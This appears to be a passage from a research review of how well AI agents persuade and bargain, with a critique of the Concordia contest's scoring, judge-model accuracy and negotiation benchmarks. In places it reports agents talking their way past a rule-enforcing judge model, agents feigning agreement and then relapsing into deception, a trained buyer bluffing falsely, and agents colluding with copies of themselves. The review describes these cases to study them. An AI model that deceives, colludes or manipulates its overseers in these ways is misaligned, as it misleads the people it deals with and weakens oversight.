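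People may also care less about an AI's earnings than about a person's. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people take turns proposing how to divide 100 points, which were worth real money. Participants offered less to a GPT-based agent than to another person. They became more willing to accept the agent's unfair offers when its earnings could go to another participant, which is the opposite of what one would expect if people distrust interested parties. But the game consisted of offers, so the agent made no claims that people had reason to doubt.

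These experiments differ in who stood to gain and in how much the recipient could lose:

| Experiment | Who gained if the AI succeeded | What the recipient risked |
|---|---|---|
| Flood game, Møller and colleagues | Nobody on the AI's side | Up to 50 cents a round |
| Quiz, Liu and colleagues | Nobody on the AI's side | The reward for a right answer |
| Book choice, Salvi and colleagues | Nobody, since chance picked the sponsored books | A book they might have preferred |
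| Fund choice, Greubel and colleagues | The bank participant, in the disclosed condition | At most about 9 pence on average |
| Property and job talks, Zhu and colleagues | The AI's assigned side, at the student's expense | Part of the surplus in a class exercise |
| Dividing points, Fu and colleagues | Possibly another participant, in one condition | Up to 100 points at 40 yen each |

Only the last three gave the AI's side a payoff that conflicted with the recipient's, and none of those involved a joint effort like the strike. The two bargaining experiments also don't separate the effect of what the AI said from the effect of what it offered. Fu and colleagues describe a study by Chen and Huang (2026) in which people playing retailers negotiated with language models playing suppliers. In most conditions, the results resembled those of bargaining between people. The models got higher prices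 when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, so the models had little opportunity to persuade with words.

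## Do the scores isolate persuasion?

An agent's score doesn't prove whether it persuaded anyone. The agent can score high by getting a good price through structured offers alone, or score low because the scenario was hard for reasons unrelated to persuasion. Smith and colleagues concluded from the Concordia contest that agents struggle where persuasion is needed, and they published enough detail for others to examine that claim.

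### What the persuasion tag compares

Haggling is the only one of the contest's five scenario families without the persuasion tag. If every scenario has its family's tags, the tag's estimated effect depends heavily on how haggling scores compare with scores in the other four. But those families also have complications that haggling lacks, such as strikes that last several days and pubs that close without warning, and any of these could lower scores.

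The regression includes the other tags to allow for such differences, but it has to separate the effects of eight tags using only five families. Coordination, hidden information and social networks all occur only in the pub family, so no result could distinguish their effects. The effect of persuasion is also confounded with those of other tags. The table gives two invented accounts of what makes scenarios hard, in points out of 100. It adds the effects directly, whereas the real regression adds them on a log-odds scale.

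| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with no tags | 60 | 40 |
| Persuasion | −20 | 0 |
| Calculation | 0 | +20 |
| Discouraging antisocial behaviour | 0 | −20 |
| Negotiation | −10 | −10 |
| Convention following | −10 | −10 |
| The three pub tags together | −10 | −10 |

In account A, persuasion is the agents' worst problem. In account B, persuasion makes no difference, and agents do better when a scenario involves sums and worse when they have to deter bad behaviour. Both accounts predict an average of 50 for haggling, 40 for the strike and 30 for each of the other three families, so more games in the same five families could not show which account is right.

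The regression still produces estimates because it starts with assumptions about how large the effects of tags tend to be and how they vary together. These assumptions make the estimates steadier, but they can't replace a scenario that needs persuasion and is otherwise just like haggling.

The overlap may be smaller than this. The published table lists tags by family, but the released code also includes tags, and individual scenarios may differ from their families there. If some pub scenarios lacked the persuasion tag, for example, researchers could compare them with the pub scenarios that had it. But the final test had only 14 scenarios. Running 25 agents through each one shows fairly precisely how hard it is, but 14 scenarios are too few to show reliably why some are harder than others. When the organisers compared agents with the ready-made "rational agent", they allowed each scenario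 its own level of difficulty. They don't mention doing so in the tag regression. If they didn't, the regression would count many games in one scenario as separate evidence about persuasion, and its margins of error would be too narrow.

A single easy scenario, such as the one with an average score close to 0.9, could produce an effect as large as the one reported. Suppose it was one of three haggling scenarios and agents averaged 0.4 in each of the other 13 scenarios. Haggling would then average 0.57 and the rest 0.40. This 17-point gap would fall within the regression estimate of 10 to 20 points for persuasion, even though it came entirely from one easy scenario.

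To isolate persuasion, designers could write two versions of the same scenario. Two versions of a strike, for example, could have the same pay, characters and number of days, but in the first, two colleagues have already decided to strike, while in the second they will do so only if someone gives them a good reason. If some agents' scores dropped more than others' in the second version, that would be much better evidence of a difference in persuasive skill than the tag is. An easier check would be to replace an agent's messages with irrelevant ones, as the Cicero study did. If the agent's score stays the same, the content of its messages wasn't raising it.

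### Whose success the score counts

The contest scored focal agents by their individual returns, meaning what each agent itself earned. Smith and colleagues report this in their account of the contest, and the Cooperative AI Foundation told entrants that it would rank submissions by their average returns. But when Smith and colleagues set out their method, they define the score as the share of players who adopt jointly cooperative strategies. They call the method an ideal standard, which practical limits kept them from fully implementing.

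The choice matters because the two scores can reward opposite results. If all five workers in the bare strike game walk out, the share of cooperative players is 100 percent, but each worker earns only 6 out of 10. If an agent talks three colleagues into striking and goes to work itself, the share is at most 80 percent, but the agent earns all 10. An agent can therefore score higher by recruiting fewer people. The organisers tried to design scenarios in which an agent would usually lose more than it gained by doing this, so the conflict was probably milder in the contest. Even so, contestants complained that measures such as the Elo ratings sometimes didn't match their intuitions about cooperation.

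Some agents had ways to raise their returns without persuading anyone. Secret_AIgent tried to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them. Sherlock looked for likely colluders and changed its strategy depending on whether it found any. In resident mode, where copies of the focal agent form the majority, either approach could produce a successful strike without any argument. The two agents ranked only 20th and 23rd by Elo rating, but a better agent with the same feature could look persuasive when it was only good at recognising itself. Separate results for visitor mode, where the agent plays with unfamiliar agents, would remove this confound.

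The scores may also reflect the limits of the language model used in the contest. Replicating the contest requires access only to Gemma 2, so this one small model apparently powered the co-players, the game master that ran the world, and the scorer, as well as the focal agents. That was fair to the teams, but it doesn't help explain why agents did badly in general. A good argument could fail because the co-player misunderstood it, the game master misreported what the co-player did next, or the scorer misread the outcome. Researchers could test these explanations by keeping the focal agent the same and upgrading the other parts one at a time. They could start with the scorer, because that would only require rescoring the existing transcripts.

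### How the ability profiles were selected

The claim that persuasion separates the best agents from the rational agent is based on the ability profiles. To build them, Smith and colleagues kept only the tags that were associated with lower scores, so that every tag in the model would represent a difficulty.

This is a sensible way to set up the model, but it makes the result harder to interpret. If haggling was easier than the other families for any reason, the persuasion tag would be associated with lower scores and stay in the model. A tag associated with higher scores, like calculation in account B, would drop out, and the remaining tags would have to account for whatever it had explained.

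The researchers also included each scenario's family in the model. If the tags follow the families, the persuasion tag is present exactly when the haggling label is absent. It would then be hard to use the model to distinguish an agent that is good at persuasion from one that is good at everything except haggling. The top agents may be more persuasive, or they may just cope better with long and complicated scenarios.

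The researchers included profiles only for agents whose scores the model could predict reasonably well, so that readers could rely on each profile as an explanation of that agent's performance. This rule is reasonable for describing those agents, but it is less suited to a general claim about what makes an agent successful, because it leaves out the agents whose results the tags didn't explain. Some of those may have succeeded or failed in ways that would count against the claim.

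Smith and colleagues offer several defences of their tags. One is that they fixed the tags before the competition began. This rules out cherry-picking, but it doesn't reduce the overlap between the tags.

They also point out that their models predicted scores better than a constant guess, which assumes that an agent does equally well everywhere. That guess is easy to beat when some families are harder than others. If a scenario's family determines its tags, adding the tags to a linear regression that includes the family won't improve the fit, because the family labels can already fit any set of five averages. It would be more useful to compare a model that includes the tags with one that uses only the family and the agent's role. Better still, the researchers could test whether the tags help predict scores in scenarios left out of the training data. They split their data into training and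 test sets, but don't say whether they kept each scenario's data in only one set.

Their last defence is that nearly all the tags lowered scores, which would happen if the scenarios really tested cooperation, but also if scenarios with more tags were just more complicated. Haggling and the village alliance have two tags each, the strike has three, and the pub and reality-show families have four. *Why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* makes the general point that results from simple scenarios may not carry over to real situations, while in complex ones it is hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Adding equally complicated scenarios that need no cooperation would help distinguish the two.

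### How far the rankings moved

If the contest measured a stable ability, the same agents should come out on top however the organisers combined the results. Smith and colleagues ranked the first phase in five ways. One was the Elo rating, and the others treated the results as an election in which the agents were the candidates:

- Copeland's method counts how many rivals each agent beats head to head.
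- Ranked Pairs accepts the clearest head-to-head results first, and ignores any later result that contradicts the order so far.
- Iterative Maximal Lotteries looks for an agent, or a mixture of agents, that no rival beats on balance. It puts them at the top and then repeats the process with the rest.
- An experimental method holds the same kind of election, but counts every run of a scenario separately instead of averaging the runs first.

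The table shows where the six agents in the final had finished in the first phase, and their final places by Elo rating.

| Agent | Elo | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Lotteries | Separate runs | Final, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 13 | 1 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| super_agent | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
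| Rational agent | 16 | 14 | 14 | 15 | 17 | 5 |
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The eventual winner ranked from 2nd to 13th in the first phase, depending on the ranking method. It ranked lowest when each run counted separately, perhaps because it had a good average but didn't beat many rivals in a typical run. In that phase, only MegaMind fits the researchers' statement that the top three agents were consistently the strongest under every method. Copeland's method ranked super_agent 6th, and Iterative Maximal Lotteries ranked fluffyagent_v16 5th.

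Small rating differences can move an agent several places in the ranking. In the first phase, only 35 Elo points separated first place from seventh. On the usual scale, the leader's expected score against the seventh-place agent is 0.55.

MegaMind's fall is harder to dismiss. It led the first phase by Elo rating but finished the final 26 points behind the rational agent. The voting rules ranked it higher, fourth of six, ahead of super_agent and the rational agent. In the first phase, agents mostly met co-players written by the organisers, whereas in the final they met one another. MegaMind may have been good at persuading naive altruists and stubborn neighbours but not rival submissions. If so, its first rating reflected how well it suited those co-players. It may also have been lucky in one phase or unlucky in the other.

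All four methods used for the final agree on the top three places, which is some reassurance about the winner. But they all used the same games, so their agreement doesn't show that the same agents would win again. To show that, the organisers would have to repeat the games and report a range of plausible ranks for each agent. This uncertainty affects the skill view because that view relies on a contrast between the top agents and the rational agent, and at least one of the top agents didn't reliably beat the rational agent.

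### When a judge model keeps the score

In the contest, a judge model turned the game master's account of events into numbers, and Smith and colleagues report no comparison with human readings. Sadab and colleagues did check the judge in their money-request games, Grok 4.1 Fast, by having it read each of the recipients' 8,882 replies twice and record any sum promised. The two readings gave the same amount 98.4 percent of the time, and a third reading settled the rest. This shows that the judge was consistent but doesn't establish that it was accurate, because it could easily mistake "I might manage $50" for a promise both times.

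To test accuracy, two people labelled 300 replies. The researchers measured how well the judge agreed with them on whether a reply committed any money, using a statistic called kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. Suppose four in five replies contain no promise. Two readers who guessed at random in those proportions would agree on 68 percent of replies. If a judge agrees with a person on 90 percent, its kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/0.32, or about 0.69.

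The researchers drew 60 of the 300 replies at random. They chose most of the other 240 because those replies looked difficult, for example when the judge's readings had differed or its confidence was low.

| | 60 random replies | All 300 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa between judge and people | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Judge and people recorded the same amount | 95% | 74% |
| The two people recorded the same amount | 97% | 95% |
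| Average difference between judge and people | $0.22 | $2.41 |
| Average difference between the two people | $0.10 | $0.44 |

The judge did almost as well as a person on ordinary replies, but much worse when the sample contained many hard ones. The two people recorded the same amount for 95 percent of all 300 replies, so most of the hard cases were hard for the judge but not especially ambiguous to a human reader.

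These errors hardly affect the study's main result, because the differences between games were so large. The errors on random replies add up to about $1.76 per game, while recipients kept everything in many games and lost the full $100 in others. The errors account for about 0.7 percent of the variance in outcomes. Even if all of that had made recipients look more different than they were, the share of variance attributed to the recipient would fall only from 47 percent to about 46. Sadab and colleagues also tested the comparison between appeals for one person and for a group under a much harsher assumption, that every reply was as hard as those in the full sample. This raised the error to about $14 per game, but the difference between the appeals stayed within the limits they had set.

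A remaining weakness is that the judge's errors differed between recipients in the full sample, which could distort findings about recipients. This is partly because the researchers deliberately sampled difficult replies from one recipient, and may also be because some recipients state their promises less plainly than others. The random sample is too small to settle this, since it has 60 replies from fifteen recipients, or about four each. The judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, also played in the tournament, and by its own readings it gave away nothing as a recipient. That is probably right, because flat refusals are easy to read, but using a different judge for Grok's games would remove the doubt.

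The same judge could distort the results of a study that measured smaller differences. If two agents each persuade 20 percent of recipients, the judge might mislabel 15 percent of refusals as agreement for the first agent, whose recipients refuse politely, but only 5 percent for the second, whose recipients refuse bluntly. The measured success rates would then be 32 and 24 percent, a gap of eight points between two equally persuasive agents. Such errors distort the results even more when success is rare. If an agent persuades 3 percent of recipients and the judge mislabels 5 percent of refusals, the measured rate is nearly 8 percent, and more than half of the recorded successes are actually refusals.

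Researchers who know how often the judge errs can correct for it:

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *g*)

Here *f* is the share of refusals that the judge counts as agreement, and *g* is the share of agreements that it misses. For the first agent, the result is (0.32 − 0.15)/0.85, or 20 percent. Both *f* and *g* have to be estimated from a random sample of replies to that agent, because a single error rate for the whole study would leave part of the false gap in place.

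Scores also depend on what the judge has to record. Sadab and colleagues had their judge label the type of each reply, such as a donation, as well as the amount. The judge agreed poorly with people on the type, with a kappa of 0.25 for a single reading across all 300 replies. In 53 percent of the cases where a reading called a reply a donation and a person didn't, the amount recorded was zero, so the judge had labeled an intention to give as a donation. The researchers used only the amounts. A study that counted donation labels would have counted many of those intentions as successes.

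A judge can also be the target of persuasion. In *CriticaLLM*, Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026) built an automated game master for a fantasy role-playing game, with a separate judge model to block actions that break the rules. They tested four models as judges, including Gemma 2, against eleven kinds of plea, such as begging, flattery and claims that other games allow the move. In one example, a player says that his character is an experienced thief and so knows how to open a lock without tools. Six of the nine experienced players who tried the whole system found its checks easy or fairly easy to get round.

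Concordia has a similar loophole, because its game master decides what happens when an agent tries to do something, and agents can describe their attempts however they like. An agent that writes "I give a speech that wins over the whole crew" might persuade the game master without persuading any worker. There is no evidence that this happened in the contest. The designers could guard against it by having the game master pass on only the words of the speech and letting each worker's agent decide whether to strike.

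### When agreement doesn't become action

Even a perfect judge can record only what a recipient says, and recipients don't always do what they say. Contestants in Concordia complained about this, and general-purpose models playing Diplomacy broke most of their promises of support.

*Persuaded but Not Aligned* (2026) measured the gap directly in a version of Among Us, a party game in which most players work together while a few secretly sabotage them. The researchers gave language-model agents deceptive goals, then tried to persuade them, through a structured dialogue, to cooperate on moral grounds. In a later "relapse test", they put the agents back in the game with neutral prompts, which no longer told them how to behave, to see whether the change would last. In the dialogue, 69 percent of agents accepted the argument, but only 46 percent kept cooperating once the pressure ended.

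When an agent's later behaviour didn't match its words, it had almost always accepted the argument and then gone back to deceiving. So about a third of the agents that accepted the argument must have done this.

A gap of that size could make a strike fail if it needs three of five workers. If each worker independently had a 69 percent chance of striking, as their promises suggest, the strike would succeed about 82 percent of the time. At the actual rate of 46 percent, it would succeed about 43 percent of the time.

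When the researchers instead tried persuading agents to behave badly, what agents said accurately predicted what they later did. Taking a third off every score based on agreement therefore wouldn't correct for the gap. Similarly, selfish appeals in the flood game had a longer-lasting effect than cooperative ones. In both cases, persuasion towards bad or selfish behaviour may have lasted because the game rewarded that behaviour, while agents who promised to cooperate had a constant incentive to break their promise.

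The relapse test doesn't show why agents relapsed. Some may have agreed only to satisfy whoever was pressing them, as the researchers' term "superficial compliance" suggests. Others may have accepted the argument but given it too little weight once the prompt no longer mentioned it. The 46 percent also includes any agents that would have cooperated under the neutral prompts without hearing the argument, so it isn't a pure measure of persuasion.

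Some tests are more exposed to this problem than others. The Concordia scores depend on what characters do, so a worker who promises to strike and then goes to work doesn't help the strike. The Cicero study compared the orders that players finally submitted. The money-request games deduct a promised sum from the recipient's balance at once, so the recipient can't back out, but the games also can't show whether an agent would keep its word. Tests that stop at a stated answer, a friendlier label or an accepted proposal are most at risk. They could add a step in which the persuader stops talking and the recipient has to choose while still tempted to go back on what it said.

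## Do stronger models, reasoning or training remove the difficulty?

Much of the evidence that agents persuade poorly comes from weak or old models, such as the small model used for every agent in the 2024 Concordia contest. If weakness is the cause, the failures should shrink as models improve. Newer models do get better results in negotiations, but not necessarily because their messages are more persuasive. An agent can also improve its results by calculating more accurately, opening with a bolder offer or holding out for longer. Scores from different games aren't comparable, so the useful comparisons are between agents that played the same game.

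### Better contracts

A negotiator can increase what the two sides gain together, or win a larger share of it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) measured both in a supply-chain game. A seller makes goods for $30 each. A buyer resells them for $60 each, but earns nothing on unsold units. They bargain over how many units the buyer will take and the total price. The buyer knows whether customers will want about 80 units or about 40, while the seller knows only that both levels of demand are equally likely. The buyer and seller take turns making offers, with messages, for up to ten rounds.

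When demand is low, the best order is 40 units, which leaves the two sides about $960 to share. An order of 60 units would leave only about $595, because most of the extra units would go unsold. Raising the payment by $100 only moves $100 from the buyer to the seller. Finding the right quantity mostly requires calculation, although a buyer with low demand may also have to convince the seller that demand is low. Sellers who made the first offer proposed about 60 units on average, which is too few for a buyer with high demand and too many for one with low demand.

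Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, three from each company. In the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself:

| Models | Share of possible gains achieved | Contracts that lost money for one side | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest from each company | 98.9% | 0.0% | 3.25 |
| Middle | 96.4% | 0.6% | 2.93 |
| Weakest | 91.0% | 19.2% | 2.75 |

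Stronger models clearly wrote better contracts. But 109 of the 138 loss-making contracts came from buyers who agreed to pay more than they could expect to earn from the goods. A stronger model avoids this error by getting the arithmetic right, which takes no persuasive skill.

The stronger models also took longer. Liang and Xu compared them with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its strategy, given what the offers so far have revealed about demand. Bargainers who followed it would settle in 1.25 rounds on average. The prompts told both sides how much delay would reduce their profits. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a profit loses a tenth of its value with each extra round. After subtracting these losses, the strongest models achieved 65.3 percent of the possible gains and the weakest 65.4 percent, compared with 96.4 percent for the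 equilibrium. Real agents exchange offers in seconds, so they may lose much less from delay.

### Larger shares

A model that plays against itself can't show whether strength makes it better at winning a larger share, because both sides improve together. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took 91 percent of the gains as a buyer from itself as a seller, so it might have been a very good buyer or a very bad seller. Liang and Xu therefore also paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. The table shows the buyer's share of the gains:

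| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini buys | 35.2% | 41.9% |

GPT-5.2, the stronger model, won more than GPT-5-mini in both roles. This agrees with Project Deal, where people with a stronger model got better terms. As a seller, though, GPT-5.2 seems to have won more mainly by waiting, since it held out 0.43 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini.

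When models from different companies bargained with each other, a model's strength poorly predicted its share of the gains. Google's Gemini-3-Pro won 66.7 percent of the gains as a buyer and 47.9 percent as a seller against the other two companies' strongest models. Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3 percent as a seller, although two copies of it had together achieved 98.7 percent of the possible gains. Gemini typically opened by claiming between 82 and 92 percent of the gains, while Qwen as a seller tended to add a modest margin to its costs. This difference in opening offers could explain much of the gap, regardless of the messages that came with the offers.

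Liang and Xu also repeated the main experiment with numerical offers and no messages. The strongest models achieved 98.3 percent of the possible gains and the weakest 87.7 percent. The gap between them grew from about 8 points to about 11. It should have narrowed if the stronger models' advantage had come from what they said. Removing messages had no detectable effect on how five of the nine models split the gains, but it did affect the other four. GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer, for example, rose from 41.9 to 51.3 percent.

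This is good evidence that stronger models can reach better contracts without talking. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because neither copy of a model could send messages. If two copies were equally persuasive, their messages might have cancelled out, so removing them would leave the split unchanged. A more informative test would remove messages from games between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. If GPT-5.2 kept its whole advantage, it would have to come from its offers.

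### A fixed opponent

TERMS-Bench, the price-bargaining test from Zhang and colleagues, gives every agent the same simulated opponent, whose decisions take no account of the agent's words. It therefore shows how much models can differ in bargaining before persuasion makes any difference. These are the average shares of the surplus for the 13 models, which were available by May 2026:

| Model | Share of surplus |
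|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.686 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.660 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.640 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.639 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.618 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.606 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.604 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.601 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.597 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.531 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.189 |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did far worse than the rest. Among the others, newer models were not always better. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4, but Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than Opus 4.6. Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, did as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers used price data for real products, 11 of the models finished in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.90), so the ranking was fairly stable.

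Zhang and colleagues also used the simulator to test how agents respond to messages. They compared pairs of simulated opponents that bargained by the same rules but differed in tone. One opponent's tone reflected its stance, so an aggressive one tended to sound negative and apply pressure, while the other always sounded neutral. All 13 models won less of the surplus when the tone reflected the stance, by between 0.9 and 7.2 percentage points, even though the extra information should have helped them or, at worst, made no difference. Zhang and colleagues think friendly remarks led agents to concede too much, while pressure made their bargaining erratic.

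This affected stronger models too. GPT-5.5 lost the most and GPT-5.4 the least, while top-ranked Claude Opus 4.6 lost 6.3 points. GPT-4o-mini lost 4.2, although it had far fewer points to lose. Because only the opponent's words differed in each pair, the comparison comes close to measuring persuasion, but it shows how easily these models are persuaded rather than how well they persuade others.

### Size and persuasion

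Two studies of persuasion itself found that stronger models were not much more persuasive than weaker ones. In one, by Zhao and colleagues, models tried to talk one another out of their answers, and weaker models were persuaded more often.

The other study, separate from the one that tested whether persuaded agents relapsed, used a game modelled on Among Us. According to *ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026), the study's main findings were that every model used most of the persuasion techniques the researchers looked for, and that larger models did not necessarily persuade more often than smaller ones. How far this counts against larger models depends on whether "more often" refers to using the techniques or to changing minds, since a model can use many techniques without changing anyone's mind.

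In Bao's own experiment, agents played two candidates and 16 voters in simulated elections on a social network. A separate language model labelled the techniques in each message, using the 25 categories from the Among Us study. Gemini 2.5 Flash's messages received by far the most labels, but Bao points out that this mainly reflects how much it posted.

Election results may not be a better measure, because so few elections were run. In six elections among three candidate models, Gemini won all four that it stood in, GPT-4.1 mini won two of four, and Claude 3.5 Haiku won none. But when Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini met in six elections with different randomly generated backgrounds for the agents, each won two and the other two were ties. Gemini's earlier wins may therefore have been luck.

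### Thinking before speaking

Many recent models can write out their reasoning, often called thinking, before they answer. Zhao and colleagues tested three models with thinking turned on and off. When the persuader used thinking but sent only its finished message, the share of recipients that adopted its wrong answer fell by 8.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 for Qwen3-32B, and rose by 1.7 for Hunyuan-7B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that thinking may bring conflicting considerations into the message.

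Letting recipients read the persuader's reasoning along with its message raised adoption by 21 points on average. Meaningless padding worked almost as well, but the content still mattered. When the researchers replaced the persuader's reasoning with another model's reasoning about the same question, adoption fell to 32.4 percent, compared with 46.3 percent for the message alone.

A negotiator usually can't use this advantage, because its reasoning contains things the other side shouldn't know. For example, a buyer might reason that the seller wants $40 and its own limit is $50, so it should offer $35. If the seller read this, it would know it could ask for up to $50. The result for hidden reasoning, which made little difference or did harm, is therefore more relevant to mixed-motive settings.

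Thinking helped recipients resist persuasion. On exam questions they had first answered correctly, recipients that thought were 3.4 points less likely to adopt the wrong answer when they saw only the persuader's message, and 10.4 points less likely when they also saw its reasoning. These averages suggest that when both sides think and the persuader shows its reasoning, the persuader still gains more than the recipient's thinking takes away. The comparison is rough because the averages cover different sets of pairs.

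Resisting a wrong answer is good, but a recipient that thinks harder may also find good reasons to refuse a useful proposal. The worker who is asked to strike might calculate a low probability that exactly two of her colleagues will strike. Better reasoning would then make her harder to recruit, unless the organiser has a plan that changes the calculation.

In bargaining, reasoning seems to help mainly by preventing mistakes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, had models buy products from a simulated seller, with and without reasoning:

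| Buyer | Deals closed without reasoning | Deals closed with reasoning | Share of surplus in deals without reasoning | Share with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 91.8% | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.9% | 91.8% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.1% | 77.5% | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 58.4% | 67.0% | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-30B | 52.9% | 66.8% | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Four of the five buyers closed more deals when they reasoned, but none got much better prices. Qwen3-30B made offers above its own budget in 25 percent of negotiations without reasoning and 6 percent with it. Liang and Xu similarly found that GPT-5.2 settled sooner when it reasoned more, but that neither the total gains nor how the two sides split them changed significantly.

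### Training a buyer

Liu and colleagues then trained a buyer by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a high numerical reward. They started with a version of Qwen3-30B that does not reason at length. The buyer bargained over 802 products with a seller that ran on the same model but did not learn. Code prevented the seller from accepting less than its cost, so the buyer couldn't succeed by confusing it into selling at a loss.

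The researchers call the reward verifiable because a program can calculate it from the final price, without asking a judge model whether the buyer negotiated well:

reward = (buyer's budget − price) / |buyer's budget − seller's cost|

If the buyer's budget is $50 and the cost is $30, a buyer that pays $35 receives a reward of 15/20, or 0.75. It receives 0 if the talks end without a deal. If it offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, the talks end and it receives −1. The training method, GRPO, compares several attempts and reinforces those that scored above the group's average.

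The buyer's tactics changed in four stages over 60 rounds of training:

1. It learned to open with much lower offers, where it had previously opened close to its budget.
2. From about round 12, its offers became so low that sellers often refused to deal, and talks dragged on.
3. From about round 20, it opened slightly higher and closed more deals.
4. From about round 30, it lowered its opening offers again, but now kept closing about 90 percent of deals, in longer conversations.

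The researchers then tested it on 128 products that it had not seen in training:

| Buyer | Average reward | Deals closed | Share of surplus in deals | Offers above budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 0.01 | 73% | 0.24 | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 0.77 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 0.40 | 92% | 0.44 | 0.0% |

Training turned a poor buyer into one that did nearly twice as well as a far more capable general model. If agents bargain badly by default, it isn't because models of this size can't do better.

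### Did the buyer learn to persuade?

Liu and colleagues attribute the fourth stage to persuasion. They reason that low offers had previously led to deadlock, so something in the conversation must have kept the sellers interested. In one example, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a beauty product listed at $70. Before training, the buyer offered $50, and when the seller asked for $60, it immediately raised its offer to its limit. After training, it offered $10, then $25, then $30, and told the seller, "I can go no higher. That's my best offer." The seller accepted $30.

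The claim was false, since the buyer could have paid $26 more. If the seller gave way because it believed the claim, the buyer persuaded it by bluffing. But the offers alone might have produced the same price. A buyer that raises its offer from $10 to $25 and then by only $5 appears to be near its limit, even if it says nothing. The buyer may have learned in the fourth stage how quickly to raise its offers. The longer conversations would fit that explanation equally well.

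The researchers could separate the effect of the offers from that of the messages by keeping the trained buyer's offers and replacing its messages with ones written by the untrained model. If sellers still accepted the low prices, training would have improved the offers, but if deals fell through, the messages would have mattered. Pairing trained messages with untrained offers would then show how much the messages can achieve without the trained buyer's offer strategy.

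A buyer trained against one seller might also have learned just that seller's weaknesses. To check this, Liu and colleagues tested the buyer against a new seller, GPT-5.4. The buyer's average reward fell from 0.77 to 0.41. GPT-5.4's reward as a buyer also fell with the same change of seller, from 0.40 to 0.18, so most of the trained buyer's drop probably came from facing a tougher opponent. The trained buyer still earned more than GPT-5.4 did as a buyer, which suggests that it had learned more than how to exploit one model.

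The trained buyer won more from a GPT-5.4 seller than GPT-5.4 did as the buyer, partly by accepting a greater risk of ending without a deal. It closed 75 percent of deals, compared with 91 percent for GPT-5.4, so buyer and seller together gained less. If the full gain from each possible deal counts as 1, the trained buyer and its seller together gained 0.75 on average, of which the buyer took 0.41. Two copies of GPT-5.4 together gained 0.91, of which the buyer took 0.18.

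Liu and colleagues report 0.408 both as the trained buyer's average reward, which counts failed talks as zero, and as its share of the surplus in completed deals. It can't be both, because a quarter of the talks failed. If 0.408 is the share in completed deals, the trained buyer's average reward would be about 0.31 and GPT-5.4's about 0.17, so the trained buyer would still be well ahead.

The seller's instructions still made a large difference. The trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.70 against sellers told to beg for a higher price, 0.50 against sellers told to insult and threaten, and 0.12 against sellers told to refuse nearly every offer. GPT-5.4 earned 0.38, 0.13 and roughly zero against the same sellers. Training helped against all three, but the sellers told to refuse nearly every offer remained hard to persuade.

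The reward also fits price bargaining better than many other mixed-motive settings. It counts only the buyer's gain in one transaction, so the buyer loses nothing by bluffing a seller it will never meet again. A strike organiser who told each of four colleagues that the other three had already agreed might win them over once, but they would discover the lie when they talked to each other. To train a good organiser, researchers would probably need a reward that covers several days and includes the consequences of being caught lying.

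### Prompts and experience

Changing an agent's instructions takes fewer resources than training it. Vaccaro and colleagues' contest is the largest test of how much instructions matter. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so any differences between agents came from their instructions or from chance. Liang and Xu report that a 2026 version of the study covers 182,812 negotiations and 286 entrants, and identifies prompting strategy as a central influence on the results.

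In the contest, warm agents tended to create more value and dominant agents tended to claim more of it, so instructions can affect both. But an agent told to be warm may make more generous offers as well as friendlier remarks, and we can't tell from the contest which of the two mattered. GPT-4o-mini was also the weakest model in both TERMS-Bench and the supply-chain game, so good instructions may have helped partly by correcting mistakes that a stronger model wouldn't make.

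A single number in the instructions can matter more than the choice of model. In the supply-chain game, buyers won 40 percent of the gains on average when their profit lost 60 percent of its value each round and sellers' profit lost only 10 percent. When the researchers reversed these figures, buyers won 71 percent. These rates of loss explained about ten times as much of the variation in buyers' shares as model strength did, although all the factors in the design together explained only 15 percent. Both sides knew the figures, so this is an effect of bargaining power. The side that loses more by waiting accepts worse terms, even if nobody makes an argument.

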